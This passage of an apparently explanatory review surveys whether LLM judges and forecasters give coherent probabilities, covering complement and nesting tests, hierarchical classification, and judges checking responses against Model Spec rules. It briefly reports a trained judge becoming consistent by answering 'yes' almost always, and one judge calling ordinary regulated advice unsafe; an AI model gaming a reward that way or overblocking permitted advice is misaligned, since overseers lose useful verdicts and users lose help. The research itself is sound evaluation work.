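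The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model assigns a very high probability to Z being the director and to Z having been born in Lyon, so it answers "Lyon" nearly every time. When the prompt then states that the director is really Y, about whom the model has little information, its answers scatter over several cities. The test counts this drop in confidence as a violation, but the model's probabilities can be perfectly coherent, because the first question was in effect about Z's birthplace and the second was about Y's. The test of the product rule has the same problem, since a model can reach its final answer through a first step other than the correct one. Chance also adds some violations, because each confidence is estimated from at most 16 samples.

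In a smaller run on other models, violation rates for the five models with results ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. The rate did not fall steadily as model size increased.

Sampling was still the most informative of the three readouts. With sampling, a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82.5% of the time, compared with less than 60% for either of the other readouts. Anyone choosing a readout by its product-rule score would have picked one that barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

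### Separate questions and questions in one conversation

A judge usually answers related questions in separate requests, without access to its other answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how much this matters for three models used as forecasters: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, which reason before answering, and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which does not. Each model wrote a single number for each question.

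They used 30 scenarios about future events. Ten paired an event with its complement, ten asked about six nested thresholds each, and ten worded the same event in two ways. In separate chats, Gemini gave the following answers:

| Rule | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% |
| | Will China not do so? | 88% |
| Nesting | Will Nvidia's stock close below $150 on any day in 2026? | 80% |
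| | Will it close below $140? | 90% |
| Rewording | Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% |
| | Will its death toll "reach four figures"? | 10% |

For almost every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions were asked one after another in a single conversation, Gemini's violation rate dropped to 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios. Filbry and colleagues conclude that these models can apply the rules but lack a common set of beliefs that persists across chats.

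The high violation rates in separate chats somewhat overstate the incoherence. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, so probabilities of 50% and 55% for an event and its complement count the same as 35% and 88%. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, and a nested series of six thresholds contains fifteen pairs, any of which could be inconsistent. A few paired questions don't match exactly. One pair asks whether Tesla will remove Elon Musk as chief executive before 2027 and whether Musk will still hold the post on January 1, 2027. If Musk resigned, both answers would be "no", so a coherent forecaster's probabilities could sum to less than 1. None of this explains why the rates drop within a conversation, since the questions were the same in both settings.

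It is less clear what the drop means for accuracy. A model that has just written 0.35 can get 0.65 for the complement by subtraction, without working through the Taiwan question again. The two numbers then sum to 1, but any error in the first carries over to the second.

Asking several questions in one request does not have this effect on Jev. Li and colleagues sent it all ten questions about an item together, in shuffled order, and its average negation gap stayed at 0.064. Feng found that 19 of 21 openly released typed-decision models gave the same answer to a question whatever else was in the request. A typed-decision model returns all its answers in one response, whereas Filbry and colleagues' forecasters could read their earlier answers before giving the next one.

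### Overlapping categories

Few tests cover categories that can apply together, although many of the faults a judge looks for can occur together. Chen and Li come close, asking for the probabilities of A, of B, of A and B together, and of A given B for each artificial population. These answers let them check the Fréchet bounds and the product rule. They could not check inclusion–exclusion, the rule that P(A and B) + P(A or B) must equal P(A) + P(B), because they did not ask about "A or B".

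Besides Jev, the tests covered Kev, an open-weight typed-decision model, and next-token readouts of Qwen3.5-4B before and after post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions).

| Rule (average violation) | Jev | Kev | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and not-A sum to 1 | 0.093 | 0.506 | 0.116 | 0.800 |
| "A and B" lies within its bounds | 0.020 | 0.155 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
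| "A and B" equals B times "A given B" | 0.084 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Yes/no matches two-option choice | 0.194 | 0.063 | 0.214 | 0.113 |

The small violations of the bounds are weak evidence of coherence, because the bounds usually allow a wide range of answers. The product rule allows only one value, and every system except Kev missed that value by far more than it missed the bounds.

Feng tests inclusion–exclusion as one of the 50 rules in JevBench, and it is not among the five that the 21 models broke most often. However, the rule is easy to satisfy, since a model can do so by answering 0.5 to all four questions. Some of Feng's bounds for three or more claims are even easier to satisfy. In 84% of the tests of the lower bound on "all of these are true", the bound was zero or below, so no answer could have violated it.

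Checking two claims at a time can also miss a contradiction among three. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities for pairs of related propositions fit a joint distribution, and points out that success on every pair does not guarantee that one distribution fits them all. For example, a judge might give each of three faults a probability of 0.5, and give any two of them occurring together a probability of 0. These probabilities are consistent for any two of the faults but not for all three, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive faults cannot add up to more than 1, and these add up to 1.5.

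### Which rules fail most

Models break rules about sums more often than rules about order. The models Feng tested passed 36.8% of the tests in which probabilities must add up and 75.1% of those in which one probability must not exceed another. Part of this difference arises because an inequality is easier to satisfy than an equation.

On the sum tests, models often fail on negation, and the wording of the negation matters a great deal. Feng's models passed 42% of the tests when the negation was a natural sentence, but only 7% when a template asked whether "yes" would be a false answer to the original question. In 87% of the failed template tests, the probabilities for the question and its negation were on the same side of 0.5. The models also passed only 8% of the tests that compared "is it option X?" with the probability of X in a multiple-choice question.

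The rule with the largest violations differs between systems, though. Among the four rules in the table of Chen and Li's results, the complement rule produced the largest violations for Kev and the post-trained Qwen model, the product rule for Qwen before post-training, and the change of format for Jev. Jev also did better on negations than on three-way sums in Li and colleagues' test.

Changing only the answer format can shrink even a large violation. Chen and Li's post-trained Qwen model gave A and not-A probabilities that summed to 1.80 on average instead of 1, the largest complement violation in their comparison. When they reversed the order of "yes" and "no" and swapped the codes that stood for them, but kept the questions and evidence the same, the average violation fell from 0.80 to 0.44.

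## Do broad categories match the subcategories inside them?

A judge can estimate the probability that an agent's report is deliberately false directly or in two steps. In the two-step method, it estimates the probability of the broad category, "contains a false statement", and the probability that a report in that category is deliberately false. Software then multiplies the two using the product rule. The judge from the earlier example gave "deliberately false" 0.25 directly and gave the broad category 0.45. If it also gives 0.60 to "deliberately false, given a false statement", the product is 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27. The probability of "false by mistake" is then 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, compared with the judge's direct estimate of 0.30.

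The two routes differ by 0.10 on the broad category, since the direct answers for the subcategories add up to 0.55 and the rebuilt ones to 0.45. On the subcategories they differ by −0.02 and +0.12, or 0.14 in total size. The broad gap can never exceed the total gap below it, because differences of opposite sign cancel at the broad level:

|−0.02 + 0.12| ≤ |−0.02| + |0.12|.

Adding such inequalities over all the broad categories and halving both sides shows why the total variation between broad categories is only a lower bound.

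### Opposite effects on two classifiers

Joy compared the routes on Jev and on Laya, an open model with about 421 million parameters. Both classified short texts rather than judging an AI's behaviour. Each system received 2,500 examples, made up of 500 factual questions from TREC, 1,000 user requests from CLINC150 and 1,000 from MASSIVE. The TREC questions are sorted by the kind of answer they call for, into 6 broad categories and 50 fine ones. The user requests are sorted by what the user wants, into 10 broad and 150 fine categories in CLINC150 and 18 broad and 60 fine categories in MASSIVE.

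For every example, each system chose among the broad categories, then among all the subcategories, and then among the subcategories of each broad category in turn, after being told to assume that the example belonged to that broad category. This took 36,000 questions per system. Disagreement in the table is the average total variation distance between the probabilities a system gave the broad categories directly and the probabilities found by adding up its answers for all the subcategories within each one.

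| Dataset | System | Disagreement | Direct accuracy | Rebuilt accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Jev | 0.219 | 72.2% | 60.4% | −11.8 |
| TREC | Laya | 0.424 | 28.8% | 34.4% | +5.6 |
| CLINC150 | Jev | 0.349 | 91.0% | 68.1% | −22.9 |
| CLINC150 | Laya | 0.587 | 23.1% | 44.4% | +21.3 |
| MASSIVE | Jev | 0.257 | 83.3% | 66.9% | −16.4 |
| MASSIVE | Laya | 0.689 | 23.8% | 33.0% | +9.2 |

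Jev lost accuracy because it did badly on the broad question, which should be the easier one because every correct fine category implies the correct broad category. On CLINC150, it chose the right broad category for only 68.3% of requests, but chose the right fine category for 91.0% when asked for it directly. Once it had the right broad category, it chose the right fine one 94.6% of the time.

For the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev directly gave "pay bill" a probability of 1.00. CLINC150 files bill payment under banking, but on the broad question Jev gave "utility" the highest probability and banking zero, so the rebuilt probability of "pay bill" was also zero. "Utility" was a sensible choice because the broad question listed only category names, without explaining which requests belong in each. Some of Jev's measured disagreement therefore comes from misleading names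 rather than contradictory probabilities.

Laya had trouble with long lists. When Joy shuffled the 150 options for a sample of 30 CLINC150 requests, Laya's direct answer changed in 61.7% of comparisons, against 5.8% for Jev. Using the broad categories replaced the list of 150 with lists of 10 and 15. In an extreme case from TREC, the question was "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?" and the correct category was "distance". Laya directly gave 0.944 to "sport" and 0.0001 to "distance". On the broad question it gave 0.966 to "numeric", and within that category 0.984 to "distance", for a rebuilt probability of 0.951. On CLINC150, the rebuilt answers corrected 337 of Laya's mistakes but replaced 124 of its 231 correct answers with wrong ones.

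These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the hierarchy because the instructions, the number of options and their order also changed. Laya's software also adjusts its probabilities by an amount that depends on the number of options. In the shuffling check, reordering the options alone changed Laya's direct probabilities by 0.45 to 0.55 in total variation, comparable to the disagreement between its routes. For Jev, reordering changed the probabilities by 0.06 on CLINC150 and 0.07 on MASSIVE, far less than the disagreement between its routes on those datasets. On TREC, the change was 0.17, not much less than the disagreement of 0.219.

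Better accuracy did not always bring better calibration. On MASSIVE, Laya's accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its expected calibration error also rose, from 0.046 to 0.124. This measure sorts predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by their size. The direct answers had a small error because Laya's accuracy and confidence were both low. Its accuracy was 23.8%, so an error of 0.046 means its average confidence was between about 19% and 28%. The Brier score, summed over categories, improved from 0.884 to 0.841 because it also improves when the right answer gets more probability.

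### Committing to the top category

Software can ask fewer questions by choosing the most probable broad category and looking only inside it. On CLINC150, this takes two questions per request, compared with eleven for keeping every branch. But it can miss the most probable subcategory. In an invented example from Joy, two broad categories have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The most probable subcategory has a probability of 0.51 within the first and 0.90 within the second. Choosing the first category therefore selects a subcategory with an overall probability of 0.55 × 0.51 = 0.28 and misses one with 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.41.

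The two procedures can select different subcategories from coherent probabilities, as they do in that example, so a different final label does not by itself show that the probabilities are incoherent. Keeping every branch was more accurate than committing to one for both systems on all three datasets, but the gain varied a lot. Laya gained 10.5 points on CLINC150 and 0.1 on MASSIVE. Jev gained 3.5 points on CLINC150 but remained far below its direct accuracy.

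### Broad options that list their members

A category name can mislead a model about what the category contains. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) avoided this problem in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* by merging options into one that names them both. They tested the d3 family of typed-decision models, which answer multiple-choice questions about images. In one example, the smallest model gave a probability of 0.98 to "upper left" as the position of a guitar. When "upper left or bottom right" was a single option, the model gave it 0.31 and chose "center".

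Across 3,427 merged options, this model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 points less than the sum of its members. In 31% of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most probable member alone, which breaks even the lenient nesting rule. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, still gave merged options an average of 5.4 points less than the sum. Jev also underrated "either Y or Z" on text, so unclear category names can't fully explain the mismatch.

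Noh and colleagues also tried to predict how strongly the smallest model would favour a merged option relative to the options left alone. The geometric mean of the member options' strengths predicted this much better than their sum. The model treated "A or B" roughly as a single option with a strength between those of A and B, instead of adding their probabilities.

### Hidden causes inferred from records

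Sometimes the broad question is about an event, and the parts are its possible causes. For example, a judge reading a claim might have to infer from the source's record whether the source is careful. The judge's answers about the parts then determine what its direct answer must be, by the law of total probability.

Potash tested whether seven frontier models follow this rule. The test was motivated by Scientist AI, a proposal for an AI predictor whose direct and rebuilt answers should agree. The models solved small inference problems and did not judge AI behaviour.

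In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model sees how many of its past reports were correct. One of them, a gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. From the stated figures, the gazette is careful with probability 0.258. The chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, which gives

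0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model that reasons correctly also answers 0.307 when asked directly about closure. Potash asked for each of the five probabilities separately, so the model could not adjust one to fit another. Other problems used inspection logs with three possible faults, or chains of linked claims about invented companies and people. Some problems gave every probability as a number, and others used words such as "usually". Every problem had an exact correct answer, computed from the numbers used to generate it.

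| Model | Average residual (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Persistent incoherence (log-odds) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
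| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. The interval for persistent incoherence, which remains after removing the noise from rewording, excluded zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT. DeepSeek's persistent incoherence is higher than its average residual because this measure squares residuals, so a few large ones dominate it. DeepSeek was nearly exact on most problems, with a median residual of 0.013.

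Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the ones rebuilt from subcategories, and Gemini's tended to be lower. But for both models, most of the incoherence varied from problem to problem, so a fixed correction would not help much.

The models had almost no trouble with problems that stated every number and had no chain of claims, where average residuals were at most 0.055. Vague wording alone was not the main difficulty, since Gemini averaged 0.08 and Haiku 0.11 on inspection logs described in words, compared with 0.64 and 0.80 on chains of linked claims described in words.

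Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. GPT and Opus reasoned least and were the most coherent, but the seven models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. Potash therefore also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that produced longer reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and every interval included zero.

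Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, varied the reasoning effort of GPT-6.1 Sol and tested it on population estimates rather than probabilities. The model estimated the populations of 30 census tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and of the smaller block groups that make up each tract. Its answers became more repeatable with effort, but the tract estimates did not get closer to the sums of their block group estimates. The median gap was 12.0% at low effort, 12.6% at medium and 13.4% at high.

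### Residuals and errors

Potash found that, within every model, problems with larger residuals also had larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1.

The residual is the gap between the direct and rebuilt answers. If they are 1.0 apart in log-odds, they can't both be within 0.4 of the truth. A large residual therefore guarantees that at least one answer is far from the truth, but it doesn't show which. A small residual doesn't guarantee that either answer is accurate, because both can be wrong in the same direction by the same amount.

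*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) found a similar pattern in answers given without probabilities. Twelve models answered multi-step questions both directly and one step at a time. On each of four datasets, the models whose two answers agreed more often were more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. Part of this correlation is also automatic, since two correct answers always agree.

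Cases where the routes clearly conflict are the useful ones for choosing between them. The next table covers Potash's cases with residuals above 0.5 and gives errors as average distances from the truth in log-odds.

| Model | Cases | Direct error | Rebuilt error | Rebuilt answer nearer the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
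| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

When the rebuilt and direct answers clearly differed, the rebuilt answer was better for Gemini, and the direct answer was better for Haiku and DeepSeek. Grok and GLM showed little difference. Opus had four such cases and GPT two, too few to tell which answer was better. Even Gemini's result, 16 of 25 cases (64%), could easily be due to chance. Across all problems, including those where the two answers nearly agreed, the rebuilt answer was nearer the truth in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

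One of DeepSeek's mistakes went against its usual pattern. A table showed how many batteries from an older and a newer production line kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. Technicians had mostly used slow charging on the older line, whose slow-charged batteries kept their capacity more often than the newer line's. The question asked how likely a random battery would be to keep its capacity if someone imposed slow charging on it. DeepSeek answered 0.67, the rate among batteries that had actually been charged slowly. It answered every question about the parts correctly but didn't combine those answers, which give the true value of 0.54 × 0.79 + 0.46 × 0.39, or about 0.605.

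### When splitting a judgment helps

Psychologists asked the same question about people, with mixed results. Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, had 107 undergraduates answer questions about themselves. Another 58 students then estimated proportions, such as what share of those with blue-eyed mothers had blue eyes. Direct estimates were about as accurate as those rebuilt from other estimates with Bayes' theorem. The two differed significantly in only nine of 48 comparisons, and the rebuilt estimate was more accurate in five of those.

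In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), business students answered 32 general knowledge questions more accurately and reliably when they gave conditional probabilities, which a formula then combined. The study attributes the benefit to smaller random errors and fewer extreme answers.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, express the random error of a rebuilt probability in terms of the errors in its parts. The standard approximation shows how this works for a hidden cause with two states. Let p be the probability of one state, and a and b the probabilities of the event in the two states. If the three answers have independent errors with standard deviations σₚ, σₐ and σ_b, then

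variance of the rebuilt answer ≈ p²σₐ² + (1 − p)²σ_b² + (a − b)²σₚ².

Suppose every answer, including the direct one, has a random error of 0.10, and p is 0.5. If a and b are 0.6 and 0.4, the rebuilt answer has an error of about 0.07, which is smaller than the direct answer's. If they are 0.95 and 0.05, the rebuilt answer depends almost entirely on identifying the cause, and its error rises to about 0.11. The formula covers only random error. If a judge consistently misjudges the cause, the rebuilt answer inherits that error. This happened in DeepSeek's conflicting cases, where the average error was 1.06 on the hidden cause and 0.63 on the event given the cause.

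Two studies of other kinds of estimate give stronger support for building an estimate from its parts. Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, had language models predict the responses of human populations. Estimates built from small subgroups often matched human data better than direct estimates for the whole population. In a larger census test by Shah and colleagues, adding up GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates for block groups cut its typical error on a tract's population from about 20% to 14%, while averaging twelve direct answers barely helped.

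The census result may not carry over to a judge's categories. The models pulled every estimate toward a typical size, so tracts with more block groups got larger sums, and such tracts tend to hold more people. But dividing "contains a false statement" into more subcategories does not make a false statement more likely, so the same pull would make the sum too high, as happened when Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14.

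Across these tests, splitting helped most where the direct answer was poor and the parts were easier. It improved the results of Laya, which did very poorly with 150 options, but worsened those of Jev, which handled them well. Gemini had the largest direct error of the seven frontier models, and rebuilding reduced its average error the most, from 0.73 to 0.66. This pattern is based on only a handful of systems, and none of them was tested as a judge of AI behaviour.

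Forecasts for the parts can also inform the overall forecast without determining it. Under a prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one forecaster writes up to five subquestions for colleagues who don't know the main question, then uses their forecasts as extra input to its own. The forecaster can overrule a bad forecast for a part, but its final number doesn't have to agree with the parts.

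A developer who wants to split a judge's question about a broad category into questions about its subcategories should define the category by what it contains, include every subcategory, and compare the judge's direct estimate with the subcategory total on cases with known answers. Without such cases, a large gap between the two estimates is a good reason to send a report to a human reviewer, but a poor reason to replace one estimate with the other.

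## Do judges contradict themselves when they apply many rules at once?

A rulebook for an AI system is a broad category with many overlapping subcategories. "The response breaks some rule" contains "the response breaks rule 7", so the first claim can't be less probable than the second. It also can't be more probable than the sum over all the rules, because every violation breaks at least one of them:

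max P(breaks rule i) ≤ P(breaks some rule) ≤ Σ P(breaks rule i).

Judges that check responses against rules often return a verdict of yes, unsure or no, which is a coarse kind of probability. Even with these verdicts, a response cannot be less likely to break at least one rule than to break a particular rule. A judge that answers "yes" when asked whether a response breaks rule 7 therefore cannot consistently answer "no" when asked whether it breaks any rule on the list.

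The probability that at least one rule was broken can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the single rules, but a judge's yes-or-no answers can violate this limit even when its probabilities are coherent. Suppose a judge gives each of 57 rules a 0.02 chance of having been broken, independently of the others. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98⁵⁷, or about 0.68. If the judge answers "yes" only when a probability is above 0.5, it will answer "no" for each rule and "yes" when asked whether any rule on the list was broken.

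Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether six judges' verdicts on a list of rules matched their verdicts on the single rules. They scored a judge's answer as 1 if it said the response broke a rule, ½ if it was unsure and 0 if it said no, and called the judge inconsistent on a case unless its score for the list equaled its highest score for any single rule. This is stricter than probability theory, since a judge that is unsure about several rules may reasonably be confident that the response breaks at least one. The extra strictness matters little here, because in nearly all the mismatches the judge found a violation of a single rule but gave a more lenient verdict on the list.

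### One rule alone and among 57

The 57 rules are one-line simplifications of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. They range from "Be warm" to "Do not encourage self-harm". Each of the 500 test cases is a user's message and an AI's response. About a third of the cases come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and about a third from WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviour. The rest come from a study that stress-tested developers' rules. Every judge saw each rule on its own and also the full list, and answered each question five times.

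In one case, a parent wanted a plain answer on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI named a dose and said that in the parent's place it would probably try it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when it was given all 57.

Depending on the judge, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the two settings, and the rate was almost always lower in the list. Many of the largest shifts were on rules of style, such as "Be concise and conversational", where leniency does little harm. But all six judges were also more lenient on "No other objectives", which forbids a model from pursuing goals nobody gave it. The Model Spec ranks 20 of the 57 rules as "root" rules, which neither developers nor users can override. Liao and colleagues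 report more lenient judgments on 15 of these. They could not properly test some of the other root rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, because almost no case involved those rules.

Inconsistency increased with the number of rules, from roughly 10–30% of cases with two randomly chosen rules to 40–80% with all 57. Randomness in the answers does not explain the increase. Repeated answers to the same question differed at a low and fairly constant rate for lists of any length, and using the majority verdict of the five answers gave nearly the same inconsistency rates.

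The share of inconsistent cases could grow with the number of rules even if judges treated each rule no worse in a longer list, because more rules give more chances for a mismatch. If each rule had a fixed, independent chance of making a case inconsistent, a rate of 10% with two rules would imply 95% with 57. The rule-by-rule comparison is better evidence for an effect of context because it holds the rule and the case fixed.

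The verdicts also don't show how much a judge's probability changed, since a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 can change a verdict just as a drop from 0.95 to 0.05 does.

### Verdicts from one call and from many

One version of the prompt required the judge to give a verdict on every rule before its verdict on the whole list. The list verdict then almost always agreed with the rule verdicts in the same answer. But when Liao and colleagues compared the same list verdicts with the judge's verdicts on single rules in separate calls, between 40% and 72% of cases were inconsistent, depending on the judge. So the judges do treat one violation as enough to fail the whole list, but their verdicts on individual rules change between the list prompt and the separate calls.

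Filbry and colleagues' forecasters also broke far fewer rules of probability within one conversation than across separate chats. A developer who checks a judge's itemized answer against its own total will therefore find almost nothing wrong, and will see the contradictions only by making 57 more calls.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same effect in the checklists that developers use for grading answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a checklist for each, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B judged each criterion both alone and as part of the full checklist, and the two verdicts matched 88.7% of the time. Every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations. A figure this low is expected if the changes are scattered, since ten verdicts that each match 88.7% of the time will all match only about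 30% of the time. Random variation again explained little of the effect, as the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when a request was repeated. Reordering the criteria alone changed some verdicts.

### Three remedies

Liao and colleagues first tried changing the prompt. The plain prompt asked only whether the response broke any rule. The second told the judge to work through the rules one by one before answering, and the third made it write down every verdict. The table gives the share of inconsistent cases.

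| Judge | Plain | Told to check each rule | Forced to write each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |

Requiring judges to write a verdict on each rule helped three of them and made two worse. The milder instruction is safer on these figures, because it significantly helped Gemma, GPT-OSS and Muse-Glimmer and did not significantly hurt any judge. But no prompt brought any judge below 38%.

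Training reduced inconsistency more, from 70.9% to 37.5% on new cases. Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Google's Gemma, rewarding a verdict on the list according to how likely it was to match the one implied by the untrained model's verdicts on single rules. They added a penalty to discourage the model from reaching agreement by changing its single-rule verdicts instead, and only 3.7% of those changed, compared with 36.4% of the list verdicts. The trained model also used more tokens to reason about the list, about 2,200 on average instead of 1,600.

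The same recipe also greatly reduced inconsistency in the smaller Qwen3-8B, but the model ended up answering "yes" to the full list almost every time. If a judge's separate calls usually find at least one violation among 57 rules, it can easily be consistent by always reporting a violation, but its answer to the full list is then useless.

The third remedy rewrote the rules and kept the judge unchanged. In a system called RuleForge, one language model edits the rules to make them less ambiguous while another looks for cases where they are still ambiguous. The system measures ambiguity by how much copies of Gemma disagree when they follow twelve different strategies of interpretation, and it penalizes edits that depart from the original intent. Liao and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the two rulesets with the highest reward. With these rulesets, 17.8% and 21.4% of new cases went from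 inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% went from consistent to inconsistent.

Both new rulesets added exceptions and an order of priority, but the orders conflict. One ranks the safety and legal rules first. The other ranks them second, below the user's explicit instructions, although in the real Model Spec no user can override a root rule. Both rulesets received a perfect score for preserving the original intent, which was possible because the simplified list had no ranking to preserve. A developer can't choose between them on consistency alone, and Liao and colleagues say that people should check any rules the system produces.

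Nobody has measured whether any of the three remedies makes judges more or less accurate. The 500 cases had no established correct verdicts, so it's unknown whether the more consistent judges were right more often.

### When other rules change what a rule means

Liao and colleagues present a legal reply to this. Courts are supposed to read a statute as a whole and to prefer readings under which its provisions don't contradict each other. A judge that interprets a rule differently when given the other 56 may therefore be interpreting it properly.

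Some of the 57 rules need to be read in light of the others. A long, detailed answer breaks "Be concise and conversational" if a reader sees only that rule. A reader who also sees "Adapt length and structure to user objectives" will excuse the answer if the user asked for detail. The first reader judges whether the answer breaks the rule on its own, and the second judges whether it breaks the rule as part of the list. These are different events, so the judgments don't meet Chen and Li's condition for a coherence check, which is that the questions concern the same event. This could explain many of the large shifts on style.

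A judge's change of verdict is harder to defend when it drops a violation without weighing one rule against another. In one case, a slightly drunk passenger asked whether to take the wheel from a much drunker husband, and the AI told the user to switch seats immediately. Given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reasoned at length and found a violation. Given the full list of rules, it reached the opposite verdict. That verdict could be defended by citing another rule on the list, "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", but GPT-OSS's only reasoning about the first rule was that the response encouraged safe behaviour. Liao and colleagues object more to this lack of explanation than to the leniency. Legal systems usually specify which law prevails, as the US Constitution does by placing federal law above state law, while a judge model settles such conflicts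 implicitly.

One test of the legal reply restored the Model Spec's five ranks. For each single-rule question, the judge now also saw the rules that outrank it, so it could excuse a violation that a higher rule required. Inconsistency fell for Gemma, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, rose for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku, and did not change significantly for Olmo. A second test counted only missed violations of root rules and list verdicts that no single-rule verdict supported. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of cases. Nothing in the list outranks a root rule, so precedence can't explain the missed root-rule violations, although the other rules might still affect how a judge reads a vague phrase such as "information hazards".

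The single-rule verdict can also be the mistaken one. A user who felt unreal asked for proof that they were a living person, and the AI suggested, among other things, gently touching the back of the throat with a toothbrush handle to trigger the gag reflex. When Gemma was given only the rule about preventing imminent harm, it wavered over whether this could injure someone, then decided it was a violation. When given the full list of rules, it found no violation. Asking about one rule may lead a judge to keep looking until it finds a violation.

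*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods against reference labels and found that judging one criterion at a time was more accurate than judging a whole checklist. Its 3,486 items ask whether an AI response met one requirement of its instructions. The comparison somewhat favours the first method, because the dataset kept only criteria on which four models had disagreed when judging whole checklists. The same four models then reviewed those criteria more closely to produce the labels, and if they still disagreed, the labels came from two other models. On a sample of 160 items, human annotators agreed with the labels 85% of the time. Separate calls are probably the better default, but that doesn't make them a reliable standard for correcting other judgments.

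### Safety criteria that judges read differently

Judges also disagree with one another about regulated advice, the subject of the rule in the melatonin case. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges from several developers the same responses and asked six yes/no questions about each, such as whether the response was safe and whether it gave warnings. Of these responses, 300 dealt with automated decisions and with advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 with openly harmful topics such as violence and crime.

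The table shows agreement among the six judges on the English responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The share of matching verdicts is in brackets.

| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
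| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

On advice and decisions, 74% of the judges' safety verdicts matched, but chance would predict about as much agreement because most verdicts were "safe". Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, reasoning that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The others read "safe" more narrowly.

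Disagreement between two judges is not incoherence, because each may be consistent on its own. A single judge comes closer to incoherence when it changes its verdict although only the wording of the response has changed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had a model rewrite each response about advice or decisions in ten ways meant to keep its content, such as making it more formal or putting the conclusion first. On safety, the judges' agreement with themselves across these versions ranged from an alpha of 0.08 to 0.65. However, some of the rewrites made the AI's recommendation more or less confident, which could reasonably change a judge's verdict.

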